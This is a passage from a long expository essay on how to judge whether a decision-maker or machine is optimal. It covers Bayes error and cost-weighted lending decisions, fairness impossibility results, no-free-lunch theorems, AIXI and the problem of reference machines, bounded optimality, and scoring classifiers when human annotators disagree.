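Suppose a bank can sort its applicants into three equally common kinds, with chances of default of 10, 30 and 50 per cent, but cannot tell apart two applicants of the same kind. The most accurate prediction for the first two kinds is that they will repay. For the third kind, either prediction is wrong half the time. Out of 300 applicants, 100 of each kind, the best rule makes on average 10 + 30 + 50 = 90 errors. A program can therefore be perfect on this information and still have an average error rate of 30 per cent.

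The Bayes error can fall when the bank learns more. If a record of other debts divides the third kind into two equal halves, with default rates of 20 and 80 per cent, the best rule predicts repayment for the first half and default for the second. It is then wrong about 20 per cent of the third kind instead of 50, and the overall Bayes error falls to (10 + 30 + 20)/3 = 20 per cent. A program that was perfect before the bank had this record no longer is, even though it makes the same decisions. But if the record had only divided the first kind into halves with default rates of 5 and 15 per cent, the Bayes error would have stayed at 30 per cent, because the best prediction for both halves would still be repayment. Extra information lowers the Bayes error only if it changes a prediction, and it never raises the error because the bank can always ignore the information.

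The Bayes error depends on the population and the set of features, and outside invented examples it has to be estimated. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* cites a test error of 0.21 per cent on a standard set of handwritten digits, which suggests that the Bayes error is very low for that task. In harder cases the estimates are rough. In one series of tests in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025), the best method had a margin of −1.3 to +1.2 percentage points with the largest samples and two features. With twenty features, the margin was −3.9 to +7.1 points. With margins that wide, a bank could not tell whether a program with a 33 per cent error rate had room to improve or was already nearly as accurate as the available information allowed.

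### What each error costs

An error rate counts every error equally. Few lenders would, since a bad loan can lose the whole sum and refusing a good customer loses only the interest. A loss function can express the difference. Let a be the cost of lending to someone who defaults and b the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If an applicant's chance of default is p, then

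expected loss from lending = p × a,
expected loss from refusing = (1 − p) × b.

The bank should refuse when pa is greater than (1 − p)b, which is the same as

p > b/(a + b).

The decision with the lower expected loss is the Bayes-optimal decision. If a bad loan costs four times as much as a lost customer, so that a = 4 and b = 1, the threshold is 0.2. If the two errors cost the same, it is 0.5. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it is the same whether the bank counts in pounds or in thousands of pounds.

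| Chance of default | Loss from lending / refusing when a = 4, b = 1 | Best decision | Loss from lending / refusing when a = b = 1 | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.9 | Lend | 0.1 / 0.9 | Lend |
| 0.3 | 1.2 / 0.7 | Refuse | 0.3 / 0.7 | Lend |
| 0.5 | 2.0 / 0.5 | Refuse | 0.5 / 0.5 | Either |

Two bankers may agree about an applicant's income, his debts and his 30 per cent chance of default, yet one refuses him and the other accepts him. Each decision is correct by the banker's own standard. They differ only in how much weight they give to each kind of error, lending to someone who defaults or refusing someone who would have repaid, and either banker would reach the other's decision by using the other's weights.

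The weights also determine how much information is worth. A bank that could not sort its applicants would know only that 30 per cent of them default. With equal weights, it would lend to everyone and be wrong 30 per cent of the time, and sorting applicants into three kinds would not lower that rate. With a = 4 and b = 1, it would refuse everyone, at an average loss of 0.7. Sorting would let it lend to the safest third, reducing the average loss to (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.53.

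Baron and Hershey used two medical examples of the same kind. In one, a physician must choose a test to decide between two equally likely diseases. The tests have average error rates of 14 and 8 per cent, so a person who only counts errors would prefer the second. But missing one disease leads to three times as many failed treatments as missing the other, and the less accurate test makes fewer of these more harmful errors. On average, the two tests therefore lead to the same number of failed treatments.

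In the other example, a woman has a 5 per cent chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the chance is at least 20 per cent. By the loan formula, that threshold means they regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as needless treatment. An X-ray would detect 80 per cent of cancers and give a false alarm in 20 per cent of healthy patients. A positive result would raise her chance of cancer to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.19), or about 17 per cent, which is still below the threshold. The X-ray therefore cannot change what they do, and it has its own costs and dangers. A patient with a threshold of 15 per cent might reasonably want it.

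### Would everyone agree that no errors is best?

If the choice of weights is open, it may look as though nothing in the evaluation is common to all judges. There is an argument that perfection itself is the exception. Suppose that a lender makes m bad loans and refuses n good payers. A judge with weights a and b gives that record a total loss of

L = am + bn.

As long as a and b are both positive, L is zero when m and n are both zero, and greater than zero otherwise. Every such judge therefore ranks a record with no errors first, however they weigh the two kinds of error. But the ranking of imperfect records can depend on the weights. Suppose one program makes 10 bad loans and refuses 10 good payers, and another makes 5 bad loans and refuses 25 good payers. With a = 4 and b = 1, the losses are 50 and 45, so the second program is better. With a = b = 1, they are 20 and 30, so the first is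 better.

The second half of that conclusion goes too far. A program that makes 12 bad loans and refuses 30 good payers is worse than either of the others under any positive weights, because it makes more errors of both kinds. Judges disagree only when one system makes more errors of one kind and fewer of the other. This is common, since a lender can usually cut its bad loans by refusing more people.

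The first half depends on the premise that both weights are positive, which some people reject. For example, an applicant might want a loan even though he would default. A bank that made no errors would refuse him, so he would prefer a bank that made at least one, and he would give the error of lending to him a negative weight.

One reply is that he wants the bank to make a mistake and can admit that it would be one, just as a guilty defendant can hope for a mistaken acquittal. This is fair if everyone judges by the bank's purpose, but it limits the argument to people who accept that purpose and differ only over how much each error matters. A charity that lends to families to get them through the winter might reject that purpose. It could regard an unrepaid loan as money well spent, and so deny that the loan was an error. The charity and the bank would then disagree about which answer is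 correct, and no choice of positive weights can express that disagreement. Road safety is an easier case, since nobody on either side of the Santa Monica argument thinks it was good that the taxi hit the girl.

Where the agreement holds, it has limited practical use. With a Bayes error of 30 per cent, no available program makes zero errors in the long run, so the judges must choose among programs they disagree about. They can at least agree that free information, used well by a lender, never increases the expected loss for any positive weights, and that enough of it would bring the loss to zero for all of them. In practice, though, information costs money, and applicants may object to a bank that wants to know everything about them.

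### Three conditions of fairness

People also care about who bears the errors. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied scores that estimate the chance that a person has some property, such as being a future defaulter. They considered three conditions for treating two groups fairly:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30 per cent really do have the property.
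- Balance for the positive class: the people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: the people who do not have it receive the same average score in both groups.

The conditions come from a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists had criticised it because its errors were harsher on black defendants than on white ones. Others answered that its scores were equally well calibrated for both. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the critics as complaining about balance and the defenders as pointing to calibration, so both could be right about the facts.

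Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold together only if the two groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each has the property, or if the available information allows perfect prediction. The result holds whether a program or a person produces the scores.

To see the conflict, suppose a bank gives 100 applicants in each of two groups a score of 0.1 or 0.5, and the scores are calibrated.

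| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who score 0.1 | 20, of whom 2 default | 80, of whom 8 default |
| Applicants who score 0.5 | 80, of whom 40 default | 20, of whom 10 default |
| Base rate of default | 42% | 18% |
| Average score of those who default | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Average score of those who repay | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Good payers refused at a threshold of 0.2 | 40 of 58 | 10 of 82 |

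A score of 0.5 means the same thing in both groups, so the bank has no reason to treat two people with that score differently. But a reliable applicant from group 1 is far more likely to receive that score, and to be refused the loan because of it, than an equally reliable applicant from group 2.

Better scoring could narrow the gap, but only perfect scoring would close it. Let x be the average score of the people who repay and y the average score of those who default. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in each group must add up to the number of defaulters in it. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, so all three conditions together require

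58x + 42y = 42 for group 1, and
82x + 18y = 18 for group 2.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. This is perfect prediction, with a score of 0 for everyone who will repay and 1 for everyone who will default. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many other solutions.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can all hold approximately only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. For example, if defaulters in both groups averaged 0.5, calibration would force the good payers to average 0.36 in group 1 and 0.11 in group 2. If defaulters averaged 0.9, the figures would be 0.07 and 0.02, and the gap between the groups would be a fifth as large. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives an identity that relates the sizes of the violations to each other and to accuracy. It measures them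 because a large imbalance is generally a more serious wrong than a small one, which an all-or-nothing condition cannot express.

The theorem's three conditions are compatible only when prediction is perfect, which seems to support the argument for agreement at zero error. But a fourth condition, statistical parity, can fail even then. It requires the average score over all members to be the same in each group, and with perfect prediction the averages in the example would equal the base rates, 0.42 and 0.18. A person who insists on statistical parity would therefore object even to a bank that never made an error, perhaps because they think the difference in default rates results from past injustice and that a lender should not pass it on.

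Later work has extended the theorem and found ways around it. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), Barocas and colleagues showed that any two of statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible, and Stewart and colleagues showed that equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration. The paper's own result covers every finite checklist of fairness criteria, not just particular combinations.

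Ways around the theorem change either what its conditions apply to or what it assumes. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who require the scores to be calibrated but require equal error rates only in the yes-or-no decisions based on them, and who work out when both are possible. The paper's own result drops the assumption that people behave the same way whatever rule they face. If people respond to the rule, error rates and the reliability of a positive classification can both be equal across groups, even when the groups differ in their costs and in the evidence available about them. A bank whose applicants responded this way could not treat their default rates as fixed, because its lending rule would help determine them.

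## Whether one decision-maker can be best in every environment

The bank in the lending examples knew how often each kind of applicant defaults. A real bank has to estimate those rates from past loans, which means assuming that future applicants will resemble past ones in some respect. A Bayes-optimal decision is best only for a given set of probabilities. A machine that could learn to decide as well as possible in any world, without assuming anything about it, would be perfect in a stronger sense.

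### No free lunch

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use bowls of oatmeal to explain the main obstacle. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell. Each feature has two possible values, so there are eight kinds of bowl. Suppose the person has tried six of them and none was tasty. Those results are logically compatible with all four possible outcomes for the other two kinds.

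| How the two unseen bowls turn out | Right answers if the guess is "bad, bad" | Right answers if the guess is "tasty, tasty" | Right answers if the guess is "tasty, bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad, tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tasty, bad | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tasty, tasty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every predictor averages one right answer out of two, because each unseen bowl is tasty in two of the four patterns and bad in the other two. Someone who concludes from six bad bowls that the next will be bad does no better on average than someone who concludes that it will be tasty.

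David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published general versions of this result, now called no-free-lunch theorems, in the 1990s. Engineers often choose between learning algorithms by cross-validation, in which they hold back part of the data and pick the algorithm that predicts it best. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, averaged over all possible problems, they would do equally well on unseen cases by picking the algorithm that predicts the held-back data worst.

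The obvious reply is that the possible problems are not equally likely. Giving the four patterns equal weight means assuming that the first six bowls carry no information about the last two, and nobody can learn in such a world. Wolpert does not claim that real problems are uniformly distributed, but he argues that anyone who prefers cross-validation or its opposite needs a reason beyond non-uniformity, since a non-uniform world could favour either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must also justify the uniform average behind his claim that all algorithms are equivalent.

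They also give a weaker result that needs no average. Any fixed rule that turns data into predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. For example, if both unseen bowls are tasty, a rule that predicts "bad, bad" gets nothing right and one that predicts "tasty, tasty" gets everything right. So no rule is best in every situation. They also cite results by Gordon Belot that, in some prediction problems, every rule has a rival that succeeds wherever it does and in other situations as well. In those problems, some rules are strictly better than others, but none is best.

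On their view, a learning method can be justified relative to a model, meaning a stated set of assumptions about the problem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence about which assumptions suit the real world. Almost all the datasets in a uniform average are patternless, whereas real datasets can usually be compressed a great deal. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks favoured the correct labels over random ones, although the tables had no spatial structure. They conclude that a single learner with a preference for simple patterns can do well on many different problems.

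That is good evidence about the datasets people have collected. Applying it to future datasets requires assuming that they will have similar structure, which is the kind of assumption at issue. Few engineers will worry about this, but it means that such a learner is good for worlds like ours rather than for every possible world.

### Weighting environments by simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built a preference for simplicity into a general measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They describe any task as a series of exchanges in which an agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but if it finds that the coins are biased, it should change its guess.

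A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of such exchanges. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The measure includes every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

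K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight.

They justified the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

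As in Jill's case, the choice best supported by the evidence may not have the best outcome. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player wins $10 each time he answers "yes", until the thirteenth time, when the questioner shoots him. Legg and Hutter still call that thirteenth "yes" the intelligent answer.

AIXI is an idealised agent that Hutter had proposed earlier. Its prior (the probabilities it gives to possible environments before it has any evidence) consists of the same simplicity weights. It updates these by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Since this maximises the sum that defines Υ, no agent can score higher than AIXI as long as AIXI and the measure use the same weights. No computer can run AIXI, but it might still serve as an absolute standard for judging real machines. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it roughly this way, and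 holds that the simplicity weights are "not an arbitrary choice" because they follow from first principles.

### The reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so K(μ) has a value only once someone chooses a reference machine, the universal computer on which the programs run. An environment with a short description on one machine may need a long one on another.

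Legg and Hutter thought that the choice of universal machine hardly mattered. If machine B can simulate machine A using a translator c bits long, then every program for A also runs on B with c extra bits. Switching from A to B therefore adds at most c bits to the complexity of anything, and they expected c to be small for reasonable machines. *Realism about the external world* (2026) says that researchers in the field normally treat the choice as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

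This works fairly well for prediction. The number of errors that Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of prediction, makes on any computable sequence is limited by the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine adds at most a constant to the limit. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a similar result for trained predictors that only approximate the ideal. If an environment's complexity never differs by more than c bits between two machines, the weights they assign differ by a factor of at most 4^c, however long the predictor runs. But this factor is about a million when c is 10. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) also notes that the error limit for any particular sequence is finite but can be arbitrarily large.

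Acting is harder than predicting because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so evidence can eventually outweigh a bad prior. But if an agent's prior makes some harmless action look disastrous, the agent may never take that action, and so never get the evidence that would correct the prior.

### How a bad prior can ruin AIXI

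Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI can get stuck in this way. For any computable policy, however poor, they construct an environment that behaves just like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever departs from it, it receives no reward from then on, which they call "going to hell". With a suitable reference machine, this environment has a very short program and therefore a very large weight. They call the resulting prior "dogmatic".

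Suppose AIXI gives this environment a probability of 10/11 and the ordinary mixture 1/11. Departing from the policy earns nothing in the first and at most 1 in the second, so its expected value is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. AIXI will therefore keep to the policy as long as the policy's expected value is above 0.1. The two possibilities look identical to an agent that never departs from the policy, so their probabilities stay at 10/11 and 1/11 however much AIXI observes.

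In a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit, the policy might get only every third bit right. AIXI would follow it and do worse than someone guessing by coin toss. The threat works only on an agent that cares about later rewards. If AIXI considers only the next reward, it learns to predict well.

Another of Leike and Hutter's priors makes every policy optimal for AIXI when the agent has a fixed, finite lifetime. In the simplest case, where every action is a yes or a no, the reference machine reads a string of bits at the start of each program and uses them to flip some of the agent's actions before the environment receives them. All such strings have equal weight, so every sequence of actions has the same effect on average. Leike and Hutter admit that the machine is unnatural, since it has no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime.

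The choice of machine can also determine which agent scores highest on the Legg–Hutter measure. Suppose a machine gives 99 per cent of the weight to an environment that pays no reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. With a suitable machine, any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

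"Subjective" is a stronger word than Leike and Hutter's proofs justify. Given a reference machine, each policy's score is a mathematical fact, even if nobody can compute it, so the score depends on a parameter rather than on an observer. Leike and Hutter also call AIXI a "relative theory", which fits better. Their result is still damaging, because it means the choice of machine is more than a technical detail.

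Policies can also be compared without weighting the environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This kind of comparison was useful in the lending example, where everyone who accepted the bank's purpose could reject a program that made more errors of both kinds. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when all computable environments count, so the standard rules none out. If a rival to policy π ever chooses a different action, there is an environment that from then on gives full reward for π's choice and nothing for the rival's. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

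### Being best in the long run

In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) reviewed the proposed definitions of an optimal agent and found only one that was both objective and non-trivial. This definition, asymptotic optimality, requires the gap between the agent's expected reward and that of the best policy to shrink to zero over time in every environment of a given class. It does not weight the environments, so the choice of reference machine cannot affect it.

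AIXI fails this test. Laurent Orseau showed that in some environments it eventually treats its current strategy as good enough and stops exploring, so it misses a better option that opens up later. An agent that uses Thompson sampling passes the test. It draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as would be best in that environment, and then draws again. Some draws make it try actions it would otherwise avoid. Leike proved that its average shortfall goes to zero in every computable environment, provided its prior gives each of them some probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives this kind of added exploration as the remedy for AIXI's problem.

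One agent can be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, but this is a weak standard. It ignores any finite stretch of time, so an agent could act at random for a million steps and still meet it. Traps, which are situations an agent can never leave and where nothing it does matters, are a more serious problem. Once an agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad and therefore count as optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore traps, since any of them might contain a hidden reward. For example, a self-driving taxi that learned this way would sometimes have to try a manoeuvre to find out whether it was fatal.

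No method can avoid the problem entirely. Leike gives a pair of environments in which the first action determines all later reward. In one, the left-hand door leads to full reward forever and the right-hand door to none. In the other, the doors are swapped. The agent has no evidence when it chooses, so no policy is certain to do well in both. Leike's positive result again depends on an assumption about the world, that agents can always recover from their mistakes. Under that assumption, if an asymptotically optimal agent plans ahead in a suitable way, its average loss per step compared with the best policy also falls to zero.

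### Natural machines and restricted classes

A defender of AIXI can say that nobody would choose a dogmatic reference machine except to prove a theorem. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rate machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that the calculation has no solution. Another suggestion is to accept only machines that need short translators to and from a trusted machine, but this still requires someone to choose the trusted machine.

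Leike and Hutter's figures also suggest that a limit on translator length might allow a machine that is dogmatic about doing nothing. With the numbers used above, the dogmatic machine needs only about 4 extra bits to simulate the ordinary one. The length of the translator in the other direction depends on how complex the enforced policy is, and doing nothing is a very simple policy.

Work from 2026 has narrowed the choice without settling it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* derives the condition that members of any class of natural machines cannot assign weights arbitrarily. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people settle on because they expect others to do the same, much as people agreed on the length of the metre. Everyone would then calculate with the same complexities, but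 this would not show that an agent scoring highly by them would do well in the world. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) recalls a proposal by Peter Sunehag and Hutter to start from one machine and construct better ones, on which the most useful programs are short. The resulting standard depends on somebody's aims, because those aims determine which programs are useful.

Another reply is to require optimality in only some computable environments. Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent's prior covers only environments where it can always return to any situation it has left, whatever it does in the meantime. If the agent also plans further and further ahead as time passes, its performance converges to the best possible, whatever weights the prior gives those environments. The assumption that the agent can always return may be reasonable for games that can be replayed, but it is a poor one for driving, because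 a driver cannot undo a collision.

### Whether evidence permits only one response

Epistemologists have a similar dispute about people. Roger White, in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), defended what is now called uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to any given claim. Suppose the evidence in a trial permitted a juror to believe that the defendant was guilty and also permitted her to believe that he was innocent. Instead of weighing the evidence, she could then take a pill that gave her one of the two beliefs at random, since either would be rational. This seems absurd, and White concluded that the evidence cannot permit both.

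Thomas Kelly replied in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2013) that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and may reasonably differ in how much they care about each. A person who is more afraid of error will wait for more evidence before believing anything. An absolutist can accept this, because such people weigh errors differently, as the two bankers do. Miriam Schoenfield's reply in *Permission to Believe* (2014) is harder for an absolutist to accept. She held that rational people can have different standards for what the evidence supports, and that each can regard her own as the most likely to lead her to the truth. A juror who sees her standards this way has a good reason to refuse the pill, since by those standards it might well give her the wrong belief.

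Schoenfield's standards play much the same role as priors. Two copies of AIXI with different reference machines could see the same history and take different actions, even though both updated their probabilities correctly. Leike and Hutter's theorems do not refute White, who could say that some further principle of reason rules out dogmatic priors. But until somebody states that principle, "the information available" is an incomplete parameter, because what a decision-maker should conclude from the information also depends on its prior. If nobody specifies the prior along with the other parameters, each judge has to supply one, and the verdict depends on who is judging.

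### The best program for a given computer

So far this section has ignored limits on computation, which make AIXI impossible to build. Hutter also described a version that limits the length of the programs it considers and its computing time per step, but Leike points out that the choice of reference machine causes the same problems for this version.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian took a different approach in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They asked which program would do best on a particular computer. For a machine M, a class of environments E and a measure of success U,

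the bounded-optimal program = the program, among all those M can run, with the highest expected value of U in E.

Their example was an automated mail sorter. A program that reads addresses very accurately is no use if the letter has gone past before it finishes, so the best program for a slow processor may be a cruder one that makes more mistakes. Harry, the doctor who had no time to work out the probabilities, would fare better by this standard than by one that assumed unlimited thought. His success would depend on whether he had a good method for choosing quickly, not on whether he chose what a longer calculation would have recommended.

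A computer with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be the best. Perfection in this sense is always possible, even if finding the program is very hard. It is also relative to the hardware, since the best program for one processor may not be the best for a faster one. But anyone can check a machine's hardware, so judges have little reason to disagree about it. They may still disagree about E and U, which the definition leaves open.

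Marwala (2019), in *Relative rationality*, goes further and concludes that machine rationality is subjective. One of his reasons is that options can tie. A traveller may find two direct flights from Johannesburg to Cairo equally good, so their utility gives no reason to choose one over the other. But when options tie for best, they are all perfect, like the nine opening moves in noughts and crosses, and judges can agree that they are. He also points out that an aircraft designer has to decide how much extra fuel use to accept for more strength. Once the designer has written down that trade-off as a weight, anyone can apply it. Much of his argument about how many variables a model should use can be answered in the same way. Given a loss function, engineers can compare the candidate models on new cases, as long as they assume that later cases will be similar.

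Marwala's last reason is that machines learn from data produced by people, who are subjective. He gives it only a sentence, but it is the hardest to counter. If the people supplying the data disagree about the correct answers, even a full list of parameters may not determine which answers a machine should give.

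## Judging a machine when people disagree about the right answer

A company that wants software to hide offensive comments cannot look up which comments are offensive, so it pays people, known as raters or annotators, to label a sample. It usually settles their disagreements by majority vote. Engineers train the software on some of the resulting labels and test it against the rest. These test labels are called the ground truth, even though another group of raters might have voted differently.

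*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compares a dataset's original labels with a new vote. For each item, five people voted on whether a picture supported a sentence, contradicted it or left it open. The result matched the original label for 83 per cent of the items first labelled as contradictions, but for only 69 per cent of those first labelled as supported. A system that had learned the original labels perfectly would therefore get 17 per cent of the first group and 31 per cent of the second wrong by the new vote.

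A vote also discards how large the majority was and who disagreed. A phrase is labeled "offensive" whether all ten raters found it offensive or only six did. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) points out that some groups find a phrase acceptable that others find offensive, so a system trained and tested on votes may reproduce the majority's view.

### The agreement ceiling

Suppose that 100 per cent of raters call one comment offensive, 80 per cent call a second offensive and 60 per cent call a third offensive. A majority vote labels all three offensive. A system that always matches the majority scores 100 per cent against the vote, but against a rater picked at random for each comment it scores on average (100 + 80 + 60)/3 = 80 per cent.

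No system that gives everyone the same answer can do better. On the most disputed comment, "offensive" agrees with 60 per cent of raters and "not offensive" with 40, and choosing between them at random gives something in between. In general,

agreement ceiling = the average, over all items, of the share of raters who give the most popular answer.

For yes-or-no questions, the gap between this ceiling and 100 per cent has the same formula as the Bayes error, with shares of raters in place of probabilities.

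Scoring by vote also hides how serious a mistake is. A system scores 67 per cent against the vote whether it wrongly clears the unanimous comment or the disputed one. Scored against random raters, it loses 33 percentage points for the first mistake and 7 for the second.

The rate at which raters agree with each other is too low a limit for software, though people sometimes use it as one. In the example, two randomly chosen raters agree about 73 per cent of the time (100, 68 and 52 per cent on the three comments). Software that follows the majority agrees with a rater more often than that.

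Estimates of the ceiling from a few raters tend to be too high. If the public is evenly split on a comment, the true ceiling is 50 per cent. But among any three raters at least two must agree, and the majority's share averages 75 per cent. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this kind of bias for emotion labels.

### Raters who contradict themselves

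A system that is told which rater's answer it has to match can exceed the agreement ceiling. It still can't be expected to score 100 per cent, because people who see the same comment twice sometimes label it differently. Let f be the chance that a rater gives a label other than their usual one. Even a system that always predicts the rater's usual label will be wrong that often, so the personal ceiling is 1 − f.

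Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimated f from repeated labels. When there are two possible answers, a rater's two labels differ if exactly one of them is a slip. The rate of self-contradiction r is therefore 2f(1 − f), which gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2.

Their largest dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, contains 1.8 million online comments, each rated as toxic or not by four to ten people. About 100,000 of the labels were repeats. On comments that 55 to 60 per cent of raters called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29 per cent of the time, so f was about 0.18. A system adapted to each rater could therefore reach about 82 per cent accuracy on these comments, while a system giving everyone the same answer could reach at most 60 per cent. Over the whole dataset f averaged 0.122, so a system adapted to each rater could reach at most about 88 per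 cent.

The formula treats slips as independent accidents, which they may not be. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one person labelled the passages of several myths and relabelled them months later. In the only myth with enough changes to analyse, 60 per cent of the changed passages took the label of the passage next to them, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. The person seems to have been unsure where one part of the story ended and the next began, rather than careless.

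### The disagreement deconvolution

Gordon and colleagues wanted a score that reflected people's settled opinions. The vote ignores the minority's opinions, while the raw labels mix opinions with slips. Their method, the disagreement deconvolution, estimates what the labels would look like if every rater gave their usual answer. Let p be the observed share of "toxic" labels on a comment and q the share of raters whose usual answer is "toxic". The observed labels come from raters in the first group who did not slip and raters in the second group who did, so

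p = (1 − f)q + f(1 − q), and therefore q = (p − f)/(1 − 2f).

If six raters out of ten call a comment toxic and the slip rate f is 0.176, the corrected share q is about 0.65. The correction enlarges the majority because slips make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. The method then draws ten labels at random in the corrected proportions and scores the system against each. Where a dataset had no repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues estimated f from how well a statistical model could predict each rater's labels from those of similar raters.

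The table gives their results for an imaginary system that always matches the majority vote and so scores 100 per cent against it on every task.

| Task | Accuracy against individual labels | Accuracy after correcting for slips |
|---|---|---|
| Which meaning of a word a sentence uses | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| What a small image shows | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| How adult a web page's content is | 79.1% | 79.5% |
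| Whether an article is credible | 49.1% | 62.6% |

The measure used for Jigsaw's comments was ROC AUC, the chance that a system ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. The imaginary system fell from a perfect 1 to 0.734, and a real network fell from 0.973 to 0.726. The results are old, but a better model would not raise the agreement ceiling, because it depends only on the raters.

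Gordon and colleagues describe the imaginary system's scores as the highest any classifier could achieve. This is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC, which rewards ranking. In the example with three comments, a system that follows the majority calls all of them offensive, so every comparison is a tie and the system scores 0.5. A system that ranked the comments by the share of raters who object would score about 0.78. The score of 0.734 therefore shows that agreement with the majority vote is a poor measure of agreement with individual people, but a higher score is possible.

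The correction is also incomplete. For 577 comments, some raters had labelled the same comment at least three times, so their usual answers were fairly clear. Using one label from each of these raters, the method moved the measured accuracy only 27 per cent of the way to the figure based on their usual answers.

### Predicting individual raters

Researchers have since tried to build systems that predict each rater's answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition called Learning with Disagreements, in which 15 teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets. One task was to predict the distribution of raters' answers to each item, and the other was to predict a particular rater's answer. The table compares the best result on the second task with a baseline that always gives the most frequent label. For the two datasets with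 a numerical scale, the error is the average distance between the predicted answer and the rater's answer, as a fraction of the scale.

| What raters judged | Raters | Best system's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply is ironic (yes or no) | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| How sarcastic a reply is (1 to 6) | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Whether a statement follows from a text | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |
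| Whether two questions mean the same (−5 to 5) | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |

The gains were largest where the same four people had labelled everything and written explanations, and the best systems used those explanations. On irony, only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of raters made irony harder, but the sarcasm data had even more, and the best system there improved on the baseline by about a third.

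These results show that individual raters are partly predictable, but not that any system beat the agreement ceiling, because the baseline does not use the item and is much weaker than following the majority. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show how the systems would handle new raters. The winning team found that examples of a rater's earlier labels helped a lot, while demographic details such as age and gender hardly helped. Another team, using a smaller model, did benefit from knowing nationality and ethnicity. According to *STABLEVAL* (2026), studies have found that language models often fail to capture how people disagree, particularly when a task requires emotional intelligence or understanding context.

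### Error, ambiguity and values

A system can predict that two raters will disagree without revealing why. One may have made an error, such as missing the word "not". They may have understood the question differently, or they may have understood everything the same way and still care about different things.

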